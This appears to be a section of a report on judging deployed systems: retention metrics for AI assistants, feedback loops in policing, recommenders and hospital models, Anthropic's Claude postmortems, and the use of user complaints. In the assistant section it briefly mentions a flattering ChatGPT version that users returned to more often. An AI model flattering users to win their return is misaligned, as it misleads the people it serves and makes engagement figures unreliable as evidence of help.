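A measure can also stop working once staff start trying to raise it. In one workshop participant's example, a company finds that people who are active on day seven tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification on day seven, more people will open the app that day, but they may have no more reason to use it on day 60.

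### Long-term measures for AI assistants

Several recent studies judge AI assistants the way Bing judged its search engine, by whether people come back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a live test of a conversational AI on more than 8,000 users. With the new version, the share of users who returned rose by 2.2 percentage points after one day and 2.6 points after seven. Sessions became 19% shorter, and total active time did not change.

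A team that wanted longer sessions would have rejected this version, and one that counted active minutes would have seen no benefit. The users also expressed more appreciation and less disagreement, so the simplest explanation is that they liked this version more. That doesn't show they were right to like it, since people also returned more often to the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

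*IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), which covers suggested opening messages, counts sessions per user and how many days a week people are active. *SkillChain* (2026) measures whether people return to a shopping assistant within seven days, how long they spend on an answer, and whether they scroll to the end. Reading time is a much weaker sign of quality than return visits, because a confusing answer can take longer to read than a clear one.

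These measures are useful only if the comparison is fair. *Sports Agent* (2026) compares a sports statistics assistant in July 2026 with an improved version in October. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October, and each user asked 1.36 times as many questions. But the researchers didn't assign people to versions at random, and there may have been more sport to ask about in October. They also withheld the actual rates, so the share of returning users could have risen from 1% to 2.4% or from 20% to 48%. The share of sessions with at least three questions rose by half, which they treat as a sign of stronger engagement. Given Bing's experience, it would be worth checking how many of those questions repeated an earlier one.

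A one-week test also gives too much weight to heavy users. Someone who opens an assistant every day is certain to be in the test, while someone who opens it on one random day a month has less than a one-in-four chance. If the change mainly helps occasional users, the test will understate its benefit.

Most of the evidence on long-term effects comes from search, advertising and social feeds. Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, and their participants thought that simple forecasts work less well for new products and radical changes. Companies could start to collect long-term evidence on chatbots by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for six months. Those users would miss out if the new model were much better, and the company would have to keep an old model running, but even a few such experiments would show which early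 signs to trust.

### What should count as success?

Someone still has to choose the long-term outcome. Kohavi and colleagues recommend customer lifetime value, which is roughly what a customer is worth to the company over the years. The platforms at the workshop also put long-term business outcomes first. Athey and colleagues' method can find the best way to combine early measurements into a forecast of such an outcome, but it can't determine whether the outcome is worth pursuing.

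Retention reflects people's own decisions about whether a product is worth using, and over a year many faults that a quick rating misses will drive them away. It works best when users can judge the product and leave easily. However, programmers in METR's first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down, and people in the four-week study of companion chatbots became attached to versions that brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. Success can also end the need for a product. A tenant who uses a chatbot to settle a dispute with a landlord may have no reason to open it the following month.

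Measuring task success would give the chatbot credit for the tenant's result. But people sometimes set themselves bad tasks, such as sending a furious message to an ex-partner, and sometimes completing a task makes more work for somebody else, such as a colleague who has to review the extra code written with AI help.

For some users, learning matters more than finishing. A hypothetical programming assistant has two versions. With the first, which writes the code, people complete 90% of their exercises but can do only 40% of similar ones unaided a month later. With the second, which gives hints instead, the figures are 70% and 60%. A student should probably choose the hints, while an accountant who needs one formula quickly should choose the code. Which version is better depends on what the person wants, so more data on the two versions wouldn't settle the question.

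A measure of well-being covers harms that the other measures miss, including loneliness and false beliefs. But the effect of one product is hard to detect because so many other things affect a person's well-being, and people disagree about what a good life involves. Many people would also find it intrusive if the maker of their spreadsheet software monitored their mood.

Users could choose the goal themselves, for instance by telling a tutor that they want to learn rather than finish. That would be better than guessing, though the Twitter audit suggests that what people ask for can be bad for others, since many preferred to see less of their political opponents. Companies also have their own interests. Milli and colleagues note that a business funded by advertising has a reason to keep people on its site longer.

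A company could reduce the risk of choosing badly by measuring several outcomes and investigating whenever they move in opposite directions, such as when retention rises by four points while task success falls by two. It would still have to decide whether to release the new version, and its users might reasonably disagree with the decision.

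## Policing, recommendation and hospital care: systems that change the data they are judged on

A company can choose a sensible outcome to measure and still measure it badly, because its own system may affect the results. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these feedback loops by which part of the process a decision affects. Some decisions affect what the company observes, as when a bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. Others affect what users see, as when a news site's recommendations shape what people read and click. A decision can also change the outcome itself, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes a default more likely.

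Such loops aren't always harmful. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender at first underestimated one group's interest in a video, and new data on the group's behaviour gradually corrected the error.

### Crime records that follow the patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes go into the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn containing a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random and patrol the matching district. They put the ball back, and if they find a crime they add another of the same colour. With a records from A and b from B, the rule is

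P(patrol A) = a / (a + b)

after a patrol in A, a rises by 1 with probability λ_A

after a patrol in B, b rises by 1 with probability λ_B

where λ is the chance that a patrol in that district finds a crime.

Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime and start with one recorded crime each, and every patrol finds a crime. The first five days might go like this.

| Day | Chance of patrolling A | District patrolled | Records afterwards |
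|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | A 2, B 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | A 3, B 1 |
| 3 | 75% | A | A 4, B 1 |
| 4 | 80% | B | A 4, B 2 |
| 5 | 67% | A | A 5, B 2 |

Recorded crime is now two and a half times as high in A as in B, and nothing in the rule corrects the difference. From this start, A's long-run share of the patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90%.

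A longer history makes such extremes less likely, but it also preserves old imbalances. If the police had 200 records from A and 100 from B only because they used to patrol A more, they would keep sending about two thirds of their patrols to A.

When crime rates differ, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give an example in which patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and 11% in district B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52%, but under the model its share tends towards 100%, possibly very slowly. If each district starts with ten records, the difference in crime rates alone would take about 37 years of daily patrols to raise B's share from 50% to 60%, and in the early years chance affects the split far more.

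Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from either district, wherever officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues tried the model on two Oakland neighbourhoods, where dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7% of them to the first. When the model used only crimes that officers found, the first neighbourhood's share approached 100%. With residents' reports given the same weight as those crimes, the formula puts the share at about 60%, so the loop distorts the division only slightly, provided that residents of both neighbourhoods are equally likely to report crime.

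The proposed correction is to discard some records of the crimes that officers find, and a larger share where patrols are more frequent. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and ten to B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Officers will find about nine crimes in A and one in B. Keeping 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B leaves an average of 0.9 records for each, which correctly shows equal crime rates. The method is closely related to the inverse-probability weighting of thumbs ratings, but the police know how likely each patrol was, while a chatbot company has to estimate its response rates.

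Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on the published algorithm of PredPol, a large supplier of such software. In simulations based on crimes that officers found, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the true distribution of crime.

The correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol. If the police always go to the places with the highest forecasts, they will find no crimes elsewhere to put in the data. The correction also assumes that a patrol is as good at finding crime in one district as in the other. If officers search more people in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate A's share of crime.

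### Oakland and Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) applied PredPol's algorithm to Oakland police records of drug crimes. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city, though estimates from a public health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm mostly reproduced the pattern in the police records, and its predictions would have led police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

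That result shows a biased forecast, but not a feedback loop. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap between its forecasts for the targeted places and for the rest then widened. The simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to the extra crimes, but not how strong the loop would be in a real city, because the 20% was assumed. As The Markup (2021) points out, the study used no predictions from a real deployment.

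PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. But *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes it predicted.

Lum worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* argue that the loop doesn't depend on the type of crime. Even if the records were representative at first, the extra crime police found in the places they targeted would distort them. This is a good argument that a loop can occur, but the loop's strength should vary with the crime. The owner of a stolen car will probably report it wherever the police are patrolling, while drug possession usually enters the records because an officer finds it.

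Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial with real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small areas to patrol, and chance determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The ethnic mix of the people arrested was about the same with both kinds of map. The areas the algorithm chose had roughly twice as many arrests as those on the other maps, but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

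The trial is reasonable evidence that the algorithm's maps did not immediately make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. But the analysts may also have been biased, and the trial was poorly designed for detecting a feedback loop. The same divisions used both kinds of map, often on successive days, so any extra crimes officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's next map as well as the algorithm's. The comparison would then miss the effect. A better test would assign each division to one method for many months and keep the divisions' data separate.

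### Recommenders tested on choices they influenced

People seldom choose a film they have never come across, so a recommender also affects the evidence about what they like. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. With recommenders trained only once, users with similar tastes made slightly more similar choices at first, but the effect faded.

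Retraining the recommenders after every round made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, with no corresponding benefit to users. Those who benefited least from the service tended to be the ones whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. In a real service, the same data could easily look like evidence that people's tastes had converged.

Developers often test a new recommender by hiding some of the users' past choices and checking whether it can predict them. Chaney and colleagues warn that this favours any recommender that resembles the one that influenced those choices. Suppose a service recommends film X to 900 people and film Y to 100 others. If 60% of the first group and 70% of the second watch the film recommended to them, the records contain 540 choices of X and 70 of Y. A new recommender that suggests X to everyone will predict 540 of the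 610 choices, while one that suggests Y to everyone will predict only 70, even though Y may be the better suggestion.

A service that records its recommendations can compare 60% with 70% instead. But this comparison is also unfair if the service recommended Y mainly to people who were likely to enjoy it. Choosing a small share of the recommendations at random solves the problem, because the people who see X and Y in that share should have similar tastes on average.

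Random recommendations are usually worse than chosen ones. Suppose people like 60% of a service's normal recommendations and 30% of films picked at random. Making 2% of recommendations random would lower overall approval from 60% to 59.4%. If the service makes a million recommendations a day and has 1,000 films, each film gets about 600 random showings in a month, enough to estimate the share of people who like it to within about 4 percentage points.

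With a million films, the same experiment would give most of them no more than one showing. The service could instead choose at random from each person's 50 most promising films, which would mean fewer poor recommendations and more data on each film. It would still learn nothing about films it had wrongly left out of the 50.

Weighting past choices by how likely the service was to show each item requires no new experiment if the service already varies its recommendations enough. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users better off and their choices less alike. They recommend that companies at least record which recommender was running when people made their choices.

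Random recommendations also can't reach people who have left the service. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users left when the system did not recommend an item to them, and their replacements tended to resemble the users who remained. One group shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89.

Pagan and colleagues describe how the same could happen with speech recognition. If a voice assistant often misunderstands people with foreign accents, they may stop using it, and the company then has even less data on their speech. The average rating might rise, because the people with most reason to complain no longer rate the assistant.

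### Successful warnings that look wrong

Sometimes people act on a prediction to stop it coming true. If police patrol an area because a burglary is forecast there, and the patrol prevents it, the forecast looks mistaken. In the Los Angeles trial, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', though the difference could be due to chance.

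*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, calls a prediction self-negating when acting on it prevents the predicted outcome. It gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon have to return and arranges extra care for them. If the care works, those patients stay at home and the predictions look wrong.

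In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 80 of those who would deteriorate. Staff treat everyone it flags, which prevents 60 of the 80 from deteriorating. The hospital can judge the model by its precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) and its sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients that it flagged).

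| | If nobody had acted | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model now appears to raise four false alarms for every correct one and to miss half the cases. Yet the number of patients who deteriorate has fallen from 100 to 40. A manager who saw only the precision and sensitivity might switch off a system that was preventing 60 cases in every 1,000 patients.

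Retraining the model on the new records could be just as harmful. It would then assign a 20% risk to patients like those it had flagged. If staff act only on risks above 50%, they will stop treating these patients, and 80 of the 100 will deteriorate again. Recording who received treatment doesn't fully solve the problem, because if staff treat every flagged patient, the data contain no similar untreated patients.

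A model's early errors can also make its later predictions worse, an effect known as error amplification. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues that describes this effect in healthcare.

A chatbot company could have the same problem if it predicted which conversations would end in a complaint and passed them to staff. If the staff handled them well, few would end in complaints, and the prediction model would seem inaccurate.

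### Harmful predictions that look accurate

The reverse can happen when doctors use a poor prognosis as a reason to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital has a machine called ECMO that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, but does not offer it to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patient dies, as the model predicted. When the hospital retrains the model, the survival rate for such patients looks even lower, partly because they did not get ECMO.

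van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can even seem to improve as it does harm. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

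Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to the survival of those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total alive | 120 | 90 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because the new policy has widened the gap between the two kinds of patient. The policy has also caused 30 more deaths within six months.

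After a model is introduced, a falling AUC can therefore be a good sign and a rising AUC a bad one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what each change means in a simple case with two kinds of patient.

| Before the model | Patients treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | High risk only | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everyone treated | High risk only | Beneficial | Harmful |
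| Nobody treated | Low risk only | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone treated | Low risk only | Harmful | Beneficial |

The warning system in the earlier example belongs in the first row of the table, and the radiotherapy policy in the last. In most hospitals, doctors were already treating some patients and not others, so the table doesn't give a simple answer. But it does show that nobody can interpret a change in the AUC without knowing how doctors made decisions before.

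van Amsterdam and colleagues also look at calibration, which means that the predicted risks match the observed rates. They prove that in their setting a model with good calibration both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions. The warning system shows why. If it predicts an 80% risk for a group, and 80% still deteriorate after staff have acted on the warning, the treatment has achieved nothing.

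These results come from mathematics and simulations, so they don't show how often real hospitals cause harm in this way. But the harmful cases appeared in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors already use prognosis to limit treatment. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, helps them avoid aggressive treatment for patients who seem unlikely to benefit. This spares patients needless suffering if the treatment would have failed, but the score's accuracy alone can't show whether it would have.

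### Testing the decision as well as the prediction

The most direct remedy is a randomised trial of the model in use. A hospital group could introduce the warning system in a randomly chosen half of its wards and compare how many patients deteriorate in each half. If the figures are 40 per 1,000 with the system and 100 per 1,000 without it, the system works, even if its precision has fallen.

Randomising wards is often better than randomising patients, because a nurse who has learned from the warnings may also watch the control patients more closely. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, a review, describes a trial that randomises groups rather than individuals as the best design for measuring a model's effect on care.

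Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to treatment, such as an ageing population. To tell these causes apart after the launch, a hospital could hold out a random sample of patients for whom the model still makes predictions but staff receive no warnings. Because no warnings prompt treatment in this group, the hospital can measure the model's precision and sensitivity as it did before the launch.

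But a holdout does much more harm in a hospital than in film recommendation. If the hospital in the example held out 100 of its 1,000 patients, about ten of them would deteriorate, including six whom the treatment would have saved. The hospital would see about eight of ten flagged patients deteriorate, but with so few patients, the 95% interval for the precision would run from about 44% to 97%.

Once a hospital knows that the treatment works, withholding it for this purpose would be very hard to justify. A held-out group is easier to defend when doctors have real doubts about the treatment, or when there isn't enough of it for everyone and a lottery would be a fair way to share it. If a hospital can't install the system everywhere at once, it can also choose at random which wards go first.

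Another option is to run the model silently before launch and compare its predictions with what happens under existing care. No patient loses a treatment they would otherwise have received, but this test can't show whether the model is still accurate three years after launch.

A hospital should also consider whether it is predicting the right thing. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted survival, but the hospital needed to know how much each patient would gain from treatment:

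gain = chance of survival with treatment − chance of survival without it

The gain from treatment was zero for patients with slow-growing tumours and 30 percentage points for those with fast-growing ones, so a good estimate of it would have led to the opposite policy. Estimating the gain is harder than predicting survival, because each patient's outcome can be observed either with the treatment or without it, but not both. A randomised trial would provide the best data for the estimate.

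A good prediction is of little use if it arrives too late or staff have no time to act on it. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares models that predict which surgical patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The simulation limits how many patients staff can see each day and distinguishes predictions available straight after surgery from those available only on the day of discharge. Under such limits, a less accurate model can be better. A model that identifies 60 of 100 patients who would otherwise return, early enough for staff to see 50 of them, will probably prevent more returns than one that identifies 80 but leaves staff time to see only 20 before they go home.

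## Claude's faults of 2025: when users noticed what the tests missed

In August 2025, users complained that the answers from Anthropic's assistant Claude had got worse. They were right, but the company's tests showed no decline. The opposite mistake is also possible, as when a hospital sees its warning system's accuracy fall and wrongly concludes that the system is broken.

### Three overlapping faults

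Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and each kind needs its own software. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which Anthropic published on 17 September, explains that three separate faults in these systems had degraded Claude's answers. The table adds repair dates from FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

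| Fault | Began | Models | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Mainly Sonnet 4 | Weaker answers | 4 September, later on Google's and Amazon's clouds |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, broken code | 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25 August | Haiku 3.5, perhaps some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Poor choices of the next word | 4 to 12 September |

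The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much worse, and two days later the share peaked at 16% in a single hour. In *Anthropic status*, Willison (2025) quotes an earlier notice in which the company said "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. That was fair for most of August but not for the last few days.

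Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 people each have one conversation of 50 messages, and 0.8% of the messages go to the wrong server. If these 400 messages were scattered at random, about a third of the users would have at least one misrouted message. If every conversation stays on one server, eight people have all 50 of their messages misrouted and the other 992 have none. The two groups could then reasonably disagree about whether Claude had become useless.

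At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. People complain about chatbots every day, and voters on Chatbot Arena had grown harsher even towards unchanged models. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate, but three faults with different symptoms produced a confusing mix of reports. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase to a routine change made that day.

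### Why the tests showed nothing

The tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a broken line of code and then fixes it, a benchmark that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user saw the error.

In the postmortem, Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a test has 500 questions and Claude normally answers 80% correctly. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 2 points. If 0.8% of the questions go to a faulty server and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by only 0.6 points. Even if 16% go there and the fault makes a quarter of the otherwise correct answers wrong, the score falls by about 3 points, which could still be due to chance. A test that ran only on healthy servers would show no drop from the fault.

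Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A complaint with the conversation attached was therefore useful even if the user didn't know what had gone wrong.

Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the systems that serve users, and build better tools for investigating feedback. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty method of choosing words with a slower, more exact one.

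### More complaints in 2026

Six months later, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, but this time they were changes to the product around the model, so better monitoring of the model servers would not have caught them.

The first fault came from a deliberate choice. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code thought by default, because some waits were so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the lower quality. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

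Most people had kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. It would have been a mistake to take this as approval and leave the default alone, because many people never change a setting, and some may not have realised that this one was making the answers worse.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Its staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because of an internal experiment and a change to the display.

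Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. The company later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public, and it tests every change to these instructions more broadly. It credits the people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Vaguer complaints were harder to use. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who, after the company's explanation, called the tool "barely usable for me in the past couple of days". Anthropic had fixed all three faults by then. The user might have found a fourth fault, had a run of bad luck or lost trust, but the comment gives too little detail to tell which.

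### What a jump in complaints can show

A complaint is strong evidence of a fault if it describes something that would hardly ever happen otherwise. One genuine screenshot of Thai characters in the middle of an English answer is enough to justify a search for the cause. "Claude seems stupid today" is much weaker evidence, because somebody probably says it every day. Neither shows how many people have the problem, because the number of complaints also depends on how readily people report it:

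complaints = answers × share with the fault × chance that a user reports it

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day, and about five users a day report foreign characters in an English answer, but one Tuesday 60 users do. If users report 1% of such answers, the number of faulty answers has risen from 500 to 6,000, or from 5,000 to 60,000 if they report 0.1%. The company can't tell which rate is right, but in both cases the fault is 12 times as common as before, and chance alone would almost never turn five reports into 60.

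This reasoning fails if users have become more likely to report the fault. A popular post about strange characters could prompt people to report something they would otherwise have ignored. In that case, the rise in reports should begin after the post, and some reports should be about older answers.

The rise may also come from new users. If the assistant has just launched in Thailand, more people may be mixing Thai and English in their requests, so the company should check whether complaints have also risen among existing users. Or the feedback form may have a new "wrong language" option, and people may be choosing it for complaints they used to file under "other", in which case the "other" category should have shrunk.

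The company could settle the question for this fault by searching a random sample of its answers for stray characters. Searching for answers that were merely less intelligent would be much harder.

Reports can also suggest which users a fault affects most. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of all users:

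group's risk ÷ average risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ b

Here b is an upper limit on how readily the group reports harm relative to the average, measured in reports per actual harm. If a group makes up 20% of users and 35% of reports, the first ratio is 1.75. If b is 1.25, the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. But if the group might report twice as readily as average, the formula gives only 0.875, so its risk may be no higher than average. The company still has to choose b, much as it has to know the ratio of response rates to correct an average rating.

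The researchers tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the threshold set at twice a group's share of vaccinations, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the statistical test, and by late March 2021 at the latest. Later studies confirmed that young men were at particular risk. The result is good evidence that the method can find a real pattern quickly, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

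A use can also account for a much larger share of complaints than of usage. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts to a Reddit forum. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 30.5% of the posts complaining about the change involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI had put such uses at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Estimating usage from the complaints would have given far too high a figure, but the complaints showed how much the change mattered to these people, which usage figures don't measure.

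Posts about programming became less common over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT for code was no longer news or because programmers had moved to other forums. Trends in posts can still give an early warning. When the researchers applied their monitoring method to the old posts, it detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

### Corrections that AI judges overlook

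When users explain what is wrong with an answer, a company might use their comments both to find faults and to train its next model. Liu and colleagues, who had sorted users' follow-up messages into types, found this feedback too noisy to be reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that Liu's team had a large model write new answers, some using users' comments and some from scratch, and that a reward model preferred the ones written from scratch.

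Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own experiment, where models revised answers that contained planted errors. For the larger of the two models, an AI judge preferred the revision made without a comment 37.8% of the time and the revision made with one 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. Yet the comments had helped the model fix more of the errors.

The judge wasn't necessarily wrong each time, because both revisions often fixed the error and the one without a comment might have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at the 205 cases in which only the revision with the comment fixed the error. The judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time, though it rated some of the rest as ties. For the smaller model's revisions, it was right 80.9% of the time.

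This is probably because the judge was only a little more capable than the larger model and tended to overlook the same errors. In another test, the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, but 72.2% when it would have needed the comment. Style also seems to have influenced the judge, which tended to favour changes in tone or layout. These were more common in revisions made without comments, while comments led to more changes in facts and logic.

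Even a vague comment helped. In a smaller sample, the smaller model fixed 49% of the errors unaided, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. Unlike a real user's thumbs-down, which may be wrong, these comments were always correct.

The judge's blind spots could explain the earlier result, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not repeat that study with a better judge. Both groups may be partly right. A model that sorted comments from real conversations classified only 47.9% as useful to anyone asking the same question. A user who asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe has given a clear correction, but a chatbot shouldn't learn to make every pasta recipe vegan. The experiments also tested only whether comments improve the answer at hand, not whether training a model on them improves its later answers.

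### Designing a way to complain

A company can collect useful complaints only if people can find the feedback form and understand it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products and found that eight had no way to give feedback on their AI features. They asked 24 specialists at the online marketplace eBay to assess some of the others, then watched 13 eBay users try a new form by reporting imaginary faults.

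The users readily chose the thumbs buttons for an unhelpful answer. But some who had a more serious or technical problem looked for a "report" link or customer support instead, often because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A company that counts thumbs-down ratings could therefore miss some of the complaints it most needs to see. Users also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest answer or the whole feature, and they tended to take "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous.

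Some products asked for both praise and criticism on their websites but only for criticism on phones, so their phone users would look less satisfied even if they were just as happy.

Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, placing them just below the answer, and adding a separate way to report serious problems. They also suggest an optional short list of common complaints and an optional comment box. This seems sensible, but their advice to move popular complaints up the list and reword or remove rare ones could create false trends. A company could measure the effect by randomly assigning users to the old or new form for a few weeks.

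The study measured whether people could find, understand and use the form, but not whether their reports were accurate or helped engineers find more faults. eBay funded the work, employs two of its four authors and reviewed the paper for confidential information, though the outside researchers ran the user tests.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems for collecting public reports of problems with a particular AI product and analysing the reports together. Social media already does this informally, but it favours problems that make good posts. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was funny and affected nearly everyone, while a fault that affects only a small group may never attract attention.

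The paper compares two American systems. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, while health agencies search vaccine reports for side effects that appear unusually often. A bank's reply may help one customer, but only the health agencies look for patterns that no single person could see. The paper argues for such systems but doesn't test one for AI, so it can't show how accurate their findings would be.

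Who runs the system also matters. An AI company can investigate and fix a fault directly, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside organisation has less information and would have to rely on publicity or legal pressure.

It is also not obvious whose reports to collect. Dai (2026) notes in *Who is the public?* that records of real conversations seldom show why someone used a chatbot or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask paid participants about both, but people willing to take part for around $10 an hour may not be typical. Some people affected by an AI system never use it. A patient whose doctor uses AI to write up an appointment may suffer from a mistake in the notes without ever seeing a feedback button.
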